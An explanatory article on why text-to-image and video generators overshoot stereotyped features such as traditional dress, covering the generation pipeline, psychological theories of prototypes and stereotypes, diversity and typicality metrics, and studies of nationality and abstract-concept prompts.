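# Why instruction-following image and video generators exaggerate typical and stereotyped features

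## What overshoot is, and how a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini image models, Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion. Video generators do the same for short clips. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. When a prompt names a nationality, a job or some other category, the pictures often show overshoot, or exaggeration, where the features that mark the category appear more frequently or in a stronger form than they do among its real members.

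Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two generators, DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for a realistic photograph of "a group of people from [country] playing soccer in a public park". The prompt doesn't mention clothes. Each generator drew the scene five times for one country, and nine of the ten pictures showed both traditional dress and clothes unsuitable for the game. Alsudais had picked a case that already looked bad, so nine in ten is not a general rate. Across all 206 nationalities in the study, 23.3% of the soccer pictures had someone in traditional dress, including spectators. The study has no count of what people in these countries really wear to play soccer. Robes on a soccer pitch can probably be called an exaggeration without one, but any claim of overshoot compares pictures with the world, so it depends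 on knowing or assuming what people really wear.

Several pieces of software turn the user's sentence into a picture, and any of them could have added the robes.

### The parts of the system

Developers begin with a very large collection of captioned images. *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's account of an image model of the same name, describes a collection of 800 million. Captions used to be whatever text accompanied an image on the web, which was often short and sometimes wrong. Microsoft instead had GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, write a new caption for every picture, averaging about 109 words. The image model learns from these pairs what goes with a country's name. If the photographs whose captions mention a country came mostly from festivals, even a model that copied its data perfectly would put too many people in costume. Outsiders can seldom check for this. Zeng, Luo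 and colleagues (2026) report in *i1* that many leading models have public weights (the numbers that training sets) but an undisclosed recipe for the training data.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers that the image model can use. Early systems relied on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Later ones moved to T5, which learned from text alone, and many recent ones use a full language model. These newer encoders bring in knowledge from outside the image collection. Lens learned only from English captions, yet it handles prompts in Chinese and French because its encoder already relates those languages to English. Associations between a country and its customs could reach the image model in the same way.

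Many systems also pass the prompt through a rewriter first, to make up for a side effect of training on long captions. Zeng and colleagues found that such training makes a model stronger overall but weaker on short prompts, and that rewriting the short prompts recovers most of the loss. The rewriter in Lens is a language model that expands a brief request into a detailed one in the style of the training captions, a step *Lens* calls standard practice. A ten-word request leaves out clothing, lighting and furniture, so the rewriter has to add them. Alsudais gives an example from OpenAI's rewriter for DALL-E 3, in which a request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home became one for a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" in a kitchen with geometric patterns, so the costume was in the instructions before image generation began.

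During training, developers mix noise into real images, and the network learns to predict the direction back towards the clean image, given the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and follows such predictions in small steps, 20 by default in Lens. It usually works on a compressed form of the image and decompresses it at the end. Most leading systems do this with a diffusion transformer, a denoising network built on the same general design as a language model. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. Ideally, a thousand starts from one prompt would yield each kind of picture in the same proportion as it appears among the training images that fit the prompt.

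Nearly everyone adds guidance. At each step, the program makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then moves further along the difference between them. The guidance scale, w, sets how much further. Setting w = 1 adds no extra push, and Zeng and colleagues used 12 in their controlled experiments. Guidance is meant to make pictures follow the prompt more closely, but it also pushes them towards whatever sets the prompt apart, so it is an obvious possible cause of exaggeration.

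Everything so far describes a base model, which has learned only to reproduce its training data. Developers commonly follow this with preference tuning, which trains the model further to produce images that people or a reward model rate higher. A reward model is a network trained on human choices between images to score new ones. Usually, the generator draws several images for one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes recent variants, including some for photo editing and face retouching. Some variants take the score from a network built to agree with human taste, others from a general multimodal language model with no special training for scoring. Microsoft tuned Lens against written scoring rubrics to remove visual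 defects, improve composition and keep scenes physically plausible. None of those aims involves national costume, but a scorer can reward features that nobody intended it to reward.

A "tuned" model is one that has been through this last stage. Giving a model the same prompts before and after tuning shows what tuning adds. *Lens* describes the images from its own pre-trained model as diverse but uneven in quality, which is roughly what one would expect of a base model. But human taste had already shaped the training data. Before any training, Microsoft removed images that an automatic predictor of attractiveness scored low, and the collection that Zeng and colleagues assembled includes pictures from Midjourney and other generators. A base model can inherit preferences from such data, so comparing it with the tuned model will understate the total effect of human taste on the pictures.

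### Skewed defaults, narrowing and exaggeration

People complain that generated pictures are biased, that they all look the same, and that they are caricatures. These complaints are different, though they sound alike, because each can be true when the other two are false.

A default is what a model draws for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. It is skewed when it departs from the real mix. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* reports on tests from 2023 in which Stable Diffusion was asked for doors and kitchens, with no location given, and tended to draw a suburban American home. This default is skewed, since more than 90% of the world's people live outside North America. But it doesn't exaggerate the features of a door, because an American look does not help anyone tell doors from windows. The doors could also still vary as much in colour and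 style as those in American suburbs do.

*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) has a similar case with people, a hypothetical generator that draws mostly women when asked for doctors. Its default is skewed, but against the stereotype that doctors are men. The paper's definition of a stereotype takes this direction into account. It subtracts the stereotyped attribute's share among real members of the group from its share in the generated pictures, and counts the result only if it is positive and larger than some margin. A generator that drew too few male doctors would therefore score zero. A stereotype in this sense is overshoot in frequency. The paper's leading illustration is the prompt for a photo of an Iranian person, which repeatedly produced beards, turbans and religious dress.

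Narrowing, which the technical literature often calls mode collapse, means that repeated generations from one prompt vary less than the real range of answers. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that a generator could draw the same few doctors over and over, with men and women in exactly the right proportion, so counting men and women would not reveal the problem. It is therefore risky to treat skew and narrowing as one fault, because a developer who fixes a skew by alternating between one stock man and one stock woman introduces narrowing.

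Exaggeration can occur without narrowing, and can even add variety. If one person in ten in a country wears traditional dress but half the people in the pictures do, the pictures are more mixed in that respect than the country is. Exaggeration can also overlap with skewed defaults. If a prompt doesn't mention dress and the pictures show too much traditional dress, the result is both a skewed default and an overshoot, because the skew is towards a feature that marks the category. Overshoot occurs without a skewed default when a requested feature is made too strong. A user may ask for traditional dress and get a costume more ornate than any that people there own. The result is a caricature, but not a skewed default, because the prompt specified the dress. Science News Explores mentions something similar in the faces Stable Diffusion drew for an attractive person. Many had eyes "bluer than real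 people's", which a count of blue-eyed faces would not detect.

### Common features and distinctive features

Which features we should expect a generator to exaggerate depends largely on what makes something a good example of a category. Psychologists were studying that question long before image generators existed.

Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that many categories have better and worse members. A chair is a better example of furniture than a telephone, although her subjects could rate both. The prototypes of a category are its best examples, the ones people rate closest to their idea or image of it. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) studied what makes a member prototypical. They took six everyday categories, such as fruit, vehicles and clothing, with 20 members in each, and had 400 students list the attributes of members, with a minute and a half for each member. They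 weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, then scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. The members with the highest scores were the ones other people had rated most prototypical. Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. The categories were held together by attributes that only some members shared, and the prototypes had the most in common with other members.

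The other half of the hypothesis was that prototypes share few attributes with members of other categories, and further experiments supported this too. A prototype therefore has many common features and many distinctive ones. A common feature is one that most members of the category have, whether or not non-members have it too. A distinctive feature is much more frequent inside the category than outside it, even if most members lack it. Rosch and Mervis expected the two kinds to coincide in natural categories of concrete objects, because they thought people form categories that are easy to tell apart. Birds fit this expectation, since feathers are common among them and unknown elsewhere.

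Nationalities are different, because people in many countries wear much the same shirts and trousers. It is hard to tell from the most common clothes where a photograph comes from, and the clothes that do identify a country may be rare on its streets. A picture of a typical citizen could show the average one or the most recognisable one, and the two may look nothing alike. "Typical" has this ambiguity in psychology too. The abstract of *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* describes experiments in which changing the response options was enough to distort people's memory of a category. The proposed explanation, learning by contrast, covers both the cases in which people find average members most typical and those in which they find extreme members most typical. Rosch's idea has since been used in the study of image generators, where *Prototypicality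 Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) applies it to automatic scorers.

*Stereotypes*, a 2016 paper by the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, gives a mathematical model of people's tendency to associate groups with their distinctive traits. It builds on Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's observation that people consider an attribute representative of a group when it is much more frequent in that group than in a comparison group. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, and only about 17% of Floridians were over 65 at the time of the 2010 census. But the red-haired Irishman and the elderly Floridian come to mind because both traits are more common in those groups than elsewhere.

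Let p be a trait's share inside the group and q its share in the comparison group. The ratio p/q measures how representative the trait is. In one version of the model, the share that people have in mind is proportional to

p × (p/q)^θ

after which one divides by the total over all traits, so that the shares again add up to 100%. The exponent θ sets the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0 people have the true shares in mind, and as θ grows the representative traits crowd out the rest.

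Two consequences matter for pictures. First, stereotypes of this kind usually contain what Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth", meaning that the group does differ from others in the direction of the stereotype, but by less than people think. Second, the stereotype of a group depends on what the group is compared with. In a laboratory experiment with collections of ordinary objects, they changed only the collection shown beside a fixed one, and people's estimates for the fixed collection moved towards whatever had become representative. The model also allows for fairly accurate stereotypes. Where groups differ greatly, as with blond hair in Sweden, the most frequent trait is also the most representative one. Stereotypes are less accurate when groups are broadly alike, because the representative trait can then be a rare one.

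The model describes people well on American politics, where voters exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and do so more on issues where the ratio is more lopsided. Its record on race and gender is mixed, and Bordalo and colleagues cite many studies that found roughly accurate beliefs. The model is a theory of human memory, so image generators may not behave the same way. Experiments on generators would have to show whether they do. Such experiments are worth running because people write captions and rate pictures, and the push in guidance rests on a similar kind of contrast.

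### The two pulls in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two pulls differ. Suppose that 10% of people in one country wear traditional dress on an ordinary day, compared with 1% elsewhere.

Narrowing favours whatever is already frequent. A simple way to imitate it is to square each share and divide by the sum of the squares. Traditional dress becomes 0.10² = 0.01 and other clothes become 0.90² = 0.81, so the share of pictures showing traditional dress falls from 10% to about 1% (0.01/0.82).

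Contrast multiplies each share by its ratio to the share elsewhere, which is the formula above with θ = 1. Traditional dress gets 0.10 × (0.10/0.01) = 1.00, and other clothes get 0.90 × (0.90/0.99), or about 0.82. Traditional dress then makes up 1.00 of the total 1.82, or about 55%. With θ = 2, its share would be 93%.

| Rule applied to the true shares | Traditional dress | Other clothes |
|---|---|---|
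| None (the real country) | 10% | 90% |
| Narrowing: square each share | 1% | 99% |
| Contrast: weight by the ratio to elsewhere | 55% | 45% |
| Both at once | 12% | 88% |

A tendency toward the common and a tendency toward the distinctive can thus push the same feature in opposite directions. If generators produced stereotypes by defaulting to the most frequent case, as the familiar explanation holds, they would show these people in trousers. If the pictures are full of robes, then either the training images were too, or something in the system favours what is distinctive.

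The result depends on the comparison, as it does for people. If we compare the same country with a neighbour where 20% wear traditional dress, the contrast rule lowers the figure from 10% to about 5%, because ordinary clothes now set the country apart.

Narrowing and contrast can be impossible to tell apart when a feature is both common in a group and distinctive of it. In tests described by Science News Explores, Stable Diffusion drew every software developer as a man, while about one in five American developers is a woman. If the starting share is 80% men, squaring the shares of men and women and rescaling them to total 100% raises it to 94%. Contrast with a comparison group that is half men also gives 94%, because dividing each share by one half doubles both, and weighting the shares by those ratios is then the same as squaring them once they are rescaled. Features that most members of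 a group lack are far more informative, since narrowing alone would make them rarer.

The last row of the table shows that counting how often a feature appears can fail to reveal either pull. With both rules in force, the figure is 12%, close enough to the true 10% to pass most checks. A generator could match the real share of traditional dress because the two pulls offset each other, and an engineer who removed only one of them would see the pictures get worse.

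## How typicality, loss of variety and exaggeration are measured

Besides counting how often a feature appears, researchers use other measures, most of which compare pictures with other pictures. Few compare pictures with the real world, which is necessary to show that generators exaggerate.

### Variety among repeated pictures

To test for narrowing, a researcher generates several pictures from one prompt and checks how alike they are. Comparing them pixel by pixel would not work, because shifting a face slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. Instead, a pretrained network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for pictures with similar content. The simplest score is the average distance between embeddings:

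D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d_ij

Here n is the number of pictures, d_ij is the distance between pictures i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs.

This average can be higher for the less varied of two sets. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit in each corner, and it falls to 0.71 when the points are spread across the square. A generator that repeats four very different pictures could therefore score higher than one that never repeats itself. The average also rises more slowly as variety grows. If a large set of pictures falls into m equally frequent and wholly different kinds, the average dissimilarity is about 1 − 1/m, so going from four kinds to eight raises it only from 0.75 to 0.88.

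Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow a better idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. They fill a table K with the similarity of every pair of pictures, from 0 for wholly different to 1 for identical, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix add up to 1, like shares, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

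VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score ranges from 1, when all n pictures are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. Doubling the number of equally frequent kinds of picture doubles the score.

For example, ten pictures of people from one country can be compared by dress alone, with a similarity of 1 for the same kind of clothing and 0 otherwise. If one person wears a robe and nine wear ordinary clothes, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros, and the score is exp(0.325), or 1.38. If five wear robes and five wear ordinary clothes, the score is 2. Similarity can also be partial. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as 1.75 pictures.

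Nine robes and one set of ordinary clothes also score 1.38. If one person in ten really wears a robe, a generator that draws robes on nine people in ten gets the same score as an accurate one, and a generator that draws them on five in ten gets a higher score. The Vendi score therefore cannot detect overshoot, and may even increase with it. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality, because the score uses no information from outside the sample.

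The Vendi score can also fall when items become less alike. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three points on a circle in which moving one point away from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They ask that a diversity measure always rise when items become less alike, always penalise duplicates, and change smoothly. No existing measure they examined meets all three conditions, and the two they constructed to meet them take too long to compute for practical use. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) describes a family of Vendi scores that differ in their sensitivity to rare items. For the ten pictures with one robe, these scores range from 2, where the rare robe counts in full, down to 1.11, where only the share of the most common kind matters. The size of a reported loss of variety therefore depends partly on which version the researcher chose.

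A bigger problem is deciding what should count as alike. Whether two pictures of the same man in front of different buildings are similar depends on whether one cares about the man or the buildings. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) built pairs of image sets in which they knew which set varied more in a particular attribute, such as material. Annotators who were asked only which set was more diverse gave the intended answer 30% of the time for sets of four pictures and 27% for sets of eight, no better than chance. Naming the attribute raised the figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. When annotators also had to count the different values in each set before answering, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%. Without a named attribute, the question had no single right answer and many annotators were probably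 judging a different attribute, so the low figures do not mean that people are bad at seeing variety.

Albuquerque and colleagues then used the method to compare five generators on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. The annotators agreed closely across 24,591 judgements. When they judged one set more varied than another, the Vendi score agreed with them about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% when the annotators' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. A small difference in Vendi score is therefore weak evidence that one model's output is more varied than another's.

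The study covered food, nature and manufactured objects. It calls a set "perfectly diverse" when every possible value of every attribute appears at least once. This is a sensible aim for someone choosing a picture of an apple, but applying it to people would need care. In a country where 1% of people wear robes, for example, even one robe in a set of eight pictures would be too many, at 12.5%.

Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, use a language model to write several versions of a prompt that differ along an axis the user chooses, such as artistic style or camera angle. They measure the variety of the resulting images with the Vendi score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using embeddings from a network trained on human judgements of similarity in a named respect. For ordinary repeated sampling in sets of four, average scores ranged from 0.124 for Qwen-Image to 0.211 for Stable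 Diffusion 3.5 Medium, equivalent to roughly 1.4 and 1.6 effective pictures out of four.

High overall variety doesn't guarantee the requested kind of variety. CADS, an earlier method that adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt, made Qwen-Image's pictures nearly as varied overall as T-DIG did (0.50 against 0.54), but less varied along the requested axis (0.29 against 0.38). A variety score can also rise because the pictures no longer show what the user asked for. When Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model to maximise variety alone, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.62, but an alignment scorer's rating of how well the pictures matched the original prompt fell from 0.87 to 0.23.

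### Typicality from denoising errors

Even a perfect measure of variety would not reveal whether a generator keeps drawing the average citizen or the most recognisable one. Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, offer a way to tell what marks a category. They add noise to a real photograph and have a diffusion model predict that noise twice, once with a label such as the name of a country and once with a neutral caption. The typicality of an image x for a label c is the average drop in error when the model has the label:

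T(x|c) = E[L(x, ε, ∅) − L(x, ε, c)]

L is the squared error of the prediction, ε is the noise, ∅ stands for the missing label, and E is an average over many samples of noise at different strengths. Part of a photograph is typical of Japan if the word "Japan" helps the model restore it.

Siglidis and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on several collections, including 344,224 street-view images, and looked for the patches with the highest scores. These included mailboxes for the United States, bollards for Thailand, and electrical warning signs for Japan. In a collection of portraits, aviator goggles were typical of the 1920s, although most people did not wear them then, and military caps were typical of the 1940s. The patches with the lowest scores gave no clue to the label, no matter how often such things appear in the photographs.

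The mathematics confirms that T measures distinctiveness. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, derive an exact relation between denoising and probability. For an ideal denoiser, half the drop in squared error, added up over all noise levels, equals

log p(x|c) − log p(x)

The first term, log p(x|c), is the log-likelihood of the image given the label, and it measures how common the image is for that label. Subtracting log p(x) removes whatever is common across all images. The difference is the logarithm of a ratio like p/q in Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes, with all images as the comparison group.

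For example, suppose again that 10% of people in the invented country from the previous section wear traditional dress, and that it appears in about 1% of all images.

| | Commonness: log p(x\|c) | Distinctiveness: log p(x\|c) − log p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional dress | −2.30 | +2.30 |
| Other clothes | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Ordinary clothes are more common than traditional dress but less distinctive. Their distinctiveness score is slightly negative because knowing the country makes them a little less likely. A base model that samples in proportion to p(x|c) will mostly draw ordinary clothes, whereas a procedure that selects pictures for high T will mostly pick traditional dress.

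T only approximates this ratio, because real networks are not ideal denoisers and because Siglidis and colleagues left out the weakest and strongest noise to get better results. The score also reflects the collection rather than the world. Some patches scored as highly typical because of flaws in the printing or scanning of old photographs, or because of how the street-view images were processed. Without fine-tuning, the scores also reflected biases from the model's original training data. T is therefore useful for finding which features a model associates with a label, but a high value does not show that a generator draws the feature too often.

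### Exaggeration and the missing baseline

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature for language models that are asked to answer questions as a member of some group, which social scientists have tried as a substitute for surveying people. A caricature must both make its subject identifiable and exaggerate the features that identify it, so neither a good likeness nor a random distortion counts.

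They measured the two conditions separately, with 100 answers from GPT-4 for each combination of group and topic. For identifiability, they trained a classifier to tell a group's answers from those the model gave as an unspecified "person", where 50% accuracy would be chance. For exaggeration, they also collected text that the model wrote as a member of the group with no topic at all. They then found the words that best separated this text from the unspecified person's answers on the topic, and used them to define an axis in embedding space. The score is the position of an answer between the two ends:

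(a − a_topic) / (a_group − a_topic)

Here a is the average similarity of the answers to the axis, and a_topic and a_group are the same average for the two reference texts. A score of 0 means the answers are no more about group identity than an unspecified person's answers, and a score of 1 means they are as much about it as text with no topic.

The classifier could identify every group. Exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas when GPT-4 wrote posts for an online forum. It was also higher on broad topics such as health than on specific ones. On computers and electronics, for instance, the simulated nonbinary person wrote about identity, while the unspecified person wrote about computers.

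Separating the two conditions would also work well for pictures, since a crowd in national dress may be identifiable without being exaggerated. But the model generates both ends of the scale. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, writing as a woman with no topic given, might praise her new vacuum cleaner, but women still received low caricature scores. The method detects drift towards the model's default portrayal of a group, but does not measure how far that portrayal is from real people.

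OASIS, the toolbox by Dehdashtian and colleagues whose definition of a stereotype the previous section described, does include the real world. Its stereotype score is

Ψ = max(0, generated share − real share)

To apply it, they generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three models and used CLIP to detect each attribute. They put the share of Iranians who wear a turban at 0.2%, but in pictures of an Iranian person the share was 27% for Stable Diffusion 2, 69% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 38% for FLUX.1. On a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP was right about beards 83% of the time and about hats 96% of the time. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so this is strong evidence of overshoot in frequency.

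Other figures in the same study are much weaker. Where Dehdashtian and colleagues could not find precise statistics, as with traditional clothing and sombreros, they treated wearing the item as a personal choice and set the real share at 50%. FLUX.1 put a sombrero in 58.6% of its pictures of Mexicans, so its stereotype score was only 8.6 points. Stable Diffusion 3 did so in 17.6% and scored zero. If 1% of Mexicans wear a sombrero on an ordinary day, which is surely closer to the truth, the scores should be 57.6 and 16.6. The 50% assumption therefore hides exaggeration of rare, distinctive features, where it matters most.

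OASIS also measures how much the pictures vary along an attribute and tracks the attribute through the steps of generation. Using the tracking method, Dehdashtian and colleagues found that beards and signs of age appeared within the first three steps of one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian person. When they projected a finished picture from the first step, it showed a man with a beard and turban, even in cases where the final picture had neither. They take this as a sign that the models are predisposed to stereotypes. However, this evidence may add little to the counts, because the image is pure noise at the first step and the best prediction is an average of everything the prompt could lead to. If most of a model's pictures of Iranians have beards, that average will have one too.

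A good baseline is hard to get because it must match both the group and the situation. The share of people who wear traditional dress at weddings can't be used to judge pictures of a soccer match. The training images may also be skewed, so finding the source of an exaggeration takes two baselines, the share in the world and the share in those images. If a base model's pictures match the training images but not the world, the data are the likely cause. Exaggeration in strength must be measured separately. Most of the studies described here have none of these baselines, so they can establish variety or distinctiveness, but exaggeration and its source remain assumptions.

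### A test with abstract concepts

In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that convey an idea well also vary how they convey it. They chose 150 Chinese words for abstract concepts, such as loyalty, freedom and marriage. For each one, they gave six models a short prompt that named the concept and ruled out text in the picture. Each model drew every concept three times, for 2,700 pictures in all.

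To score how well a picture conveys a word's meaning, Wang and colleagues turned dictionary definitions into questions about what the picture shows. Seven graduate students in linguistics revised and weighted the questions. For loyalty, one question is whether one party gives another lasting support. The questions don't specify which objects or scenes should express this. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered each question with 0, 0.5 or 1, and a picture passed if its weighted average was at least 0.6.

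Wang and colleagues measured the variety among each concept's three pictures in two ways. Image distance is the average distance between the pictures' embeddings. For metaphor distance, a vision-language model described the central visual metaphor of each picture, and they compared the embeddings of those descriptions. Some sets of pictures were above the median for image distance but below it for metaphor distance. They call this pseudo-diversity, meaning that the style and composition change but the idea stays the same. They classed sets below both medians as low-diversity.

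| Model | Pictures that pass on meaning | Image distance | Metaphor distance | Pseudo-diverse concepts | Low-diversity concepts (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 0.173 | 0.138 | 6.0% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 79.6% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 20.0% | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.228 | 0.194 | 12.0% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 0.274 | 0.262 | 14.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 0.297 | 0.280 | 10.7% | 26 |
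| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.286 | 0.198 | 31.3% | 37 |

GPT-Image-2 conveys the concept best and is the least varied on both measures. It kept drawing wedding rings and hearts for marriage, and a bird in flight for freedom. The metaphor measure is useful for models like NextStep-1.1, whose pictures look varied but often repeat one idea.

Weak models may produce more varied pictures simply because they miss the concept, and there are many more ways to miss a concept than to convey it. Lower variety in better models therefore doesn't establish that they improved by settling on one stock symbol. Qwen-Image had the most varied pictures of the six models here, but a version of it was the least varied of four in the tests by Khanuja and colleagues, which used ordinary prompts. This difference could mean that its variety here came from missing the concepts, though the versions and the models used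 for comparison differ.

To check whether failed pictures had inflated the variety scores, Wang and colleagues kept only the 440 sets with at least two passing pictures. The average image distance fell from 0.251 to 0.226, as expected if failures had added variety. But the filter also changed the mix of models, leaving 136 sets from GPT-Image-2 and only 15 from NextStep-1.1, so the researchers used the unfiltered sets to compare models. Gemini is a fairer comparison with GPT-Image-2 because it passes nearly 80% of the time, and it still has fewer than half as many low-diversity concepts. About 92 of Gemini's pictures failed, which could account for the difference of 63 concepts if the failures were spread thinly over many concepts. But failures probably cluster on hard concepts, which would make this unlikely. Comparing the two models only on concepts where all six of their pictures pass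 would show whether failures explain the difference.

Three pictures are also a small sample for judging a single concept. A model that draws rings for marriage 80% of the time will produce three ring pictures in a row about half the time, so the examples of marriage and freedom do not show that the model always draws the same thing for those concepts. The total of 112 is more reliable because it is based on 150 concepts.

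The scores for meaning are less reliable. On 90 pictures that people also rated, the automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the human ones, while the human annotators had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. Random errors mostly cancel out over 450 pictures per model, so the gap between 90% and 13% is unlikely to come from noise, but a consistent bias would not cancel out. If the judge recognised a concept more readily from its stock symbol, a model that used stock symbols would get high marks for meaning and low marks for variety whatever its real abilities. A separate test also casts doubt on the scores. A different model was shown one picture and had to choose which of two related concepts it depicted. It was right for 91% of Qwen-Image's pictures, the best result of any generator, and for 82% of GPT-Image-2's. Qwen-Image's pictures should not be so easy to match with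 the right word if they missed their concept nearly 90% of the time, as the meaning scores imply.

"Low diversity" here also means low compared with the other five models, because the medians come from the same 900 sets. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to draw the concepts, and three human illustrators might well have drawn rings for marriage too. The result is good evidence that GPT-Image-2 varies less than its rivals, but weaker evidence that it varies less than people would. It cannot show overshoot, because nobody has established how often rings should appear in pictures of marriage.

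## What image models draw when a prompt names a nationality, group or role

The robes on the soccer pitch come from a study by Alsudais that covered 206 of the 209 countries on the World Bank's list. It left out Sudan, South Sudan and Myanmar because prompts that named them did not produce images. The prompts did not mention clothes and described soccer and four everyday scenes: a couple cooking at home, a group drinking coffee in a coffee shop, a group jogging, and one person working at home on a laptop. DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each drew every scene once per nationality, for a total of 2,060 pictures.

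Alsudais labelled every picture by hand. A picture counted as traditional if at least one person's outfit looked traditional, even if the style belonged to a neighbouring country. In the two sports scenes, a second label marked clothes unsuitable for the activity, such as robes or business suits.

Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the pictures overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. It was also more common for poorer countries, at 53.3% for the low-income group and 41.6% for the lower-middle-income group, though region predicted it better than income did. Gemini, the newer model, drew traditional dress less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%). This is only a partial improvement, because Gemini concentrated it more in particular regions. Of Gemini's 21 pictures of couples cooking in the Middle East and North Africa,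 19 showed traditional dress. Gemini also drew unsuitable clothes in more of its sports pictures than DALL-E 3 did (18.2% against 13.6%).

Alsudais has no data on how often people actually wear traditional clothes. Many people in the Gulf states and South Asia wear them every day, so a high figure there could be accurate for some scenes. The sports pictures are better evidence of exaggeration, because 15.9% of them showed unsuitable clothes of some kind. The study measures the models' defaults in every scene, and in the sports scenes the default is very probably an overshoot too. It cannot show narrowing, because each model drew each scene only once per country.

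| Scene | Pictures with traditional dress (both models) | DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts containing "traditional" |
|---|---|---|
| Couple cooking | 44.7% | 88.5% |
| Group drinking coffee | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Group playing soccer | 23.3% | 4.3% |
| Group jogging | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| One person on a laptop | 12.1% | 1.0% |

Some of the variation between scenes comes from the number of people in them, since a picture gets the label if even one person wears traditional dress. If each person independently had a 12% chance of wearing it, as in the laptop scene, a group of four would include at least one costume about 40% of the time. That is close to the figure for the coffee scene. The figures for joggers and soccer players are well below 40%, so the activity seems to affect what the models draw. By the same calculation, a couple would include a costume only 23% of the time, and the figure for the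 cooking couples is far higher. The comparison is rough, because many of the laptop pictures show only the upper body and people in the same picture tend to dress alike, but something about the cooking scene probably makes traditional dress more likely.

### What the rewriter and the scorers contributed

DALL-E 3's prompt rewriter may be one reason its pictures show traditional dress. Alsudais checked the rewritten prompts, which OpenAI's interface returns, and found the word "traditional" in 50.3% of those behind pictures with traditional dress, compared with 16.6% of the others.

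This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the cooking prompts gained the word, often perhaps to describe the food or the kitchen, and cooking also had the most costumes. Pooling the five scenes would therefore produce a gap even if the word had no effect on anyone's clothes. Half of DALL-E 3's pictures with traditional dress also came from rewritten prompts without the word, though some of those prompts may have specified a costume in other terms. One rewritten prompt described people "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting picture received both labels. Alsudais did not delete such phrases and generate the same scenes again, which would be necessary to measure the rewriter's contribution.

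Alsudais also used CLIP, a similar network called ALIGN, and the language model GPT-4.1 mini to score how well the pictures matched the original prompts, which name a country but no clothes. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. GPT-4.1 mini's average was 80.0 for those pictures and 74.4 for the others.

The most informative comparison uses pairs of shorter prompts that differ only in whether they name the country. The figures below show how many standard deviations the average score of pictures from prompts that name the country is above or below the average for those from prompts that don't.

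| Scorer | Traditional dress, country named | Traditional dress, no country | Unsuitable sports clothes, country named | Unsuitable sports clothes, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| ALIGN | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.33 | −0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.42 | −0.14 | +0.24 | −0.53 |

When the prompt did not name a country, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini favoured ordinary clothes, while CLIP still favoured traditional dress, though less strongly. GPT-4.1 mini gave clearly lower scores to joggers and players in unsuitable clothes when the prompt described only the sport, but higher scores when the prompt also named a country. It could evidently detect that the clothes did not fit the activity, but the country's name had a stronger effect on its scores.

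The pictures with traditional dress come mostly from different countries than the pictures without it, so part of the pattern could arise if the scorer recognises Egypt more easily than Belgium, whatever people are wearing. Comparing costumed and ordinary pictures from the same country would remove this doubt. Whatever the cause, a developer who used these scores to choose between pictures would tend to keep the costumes.

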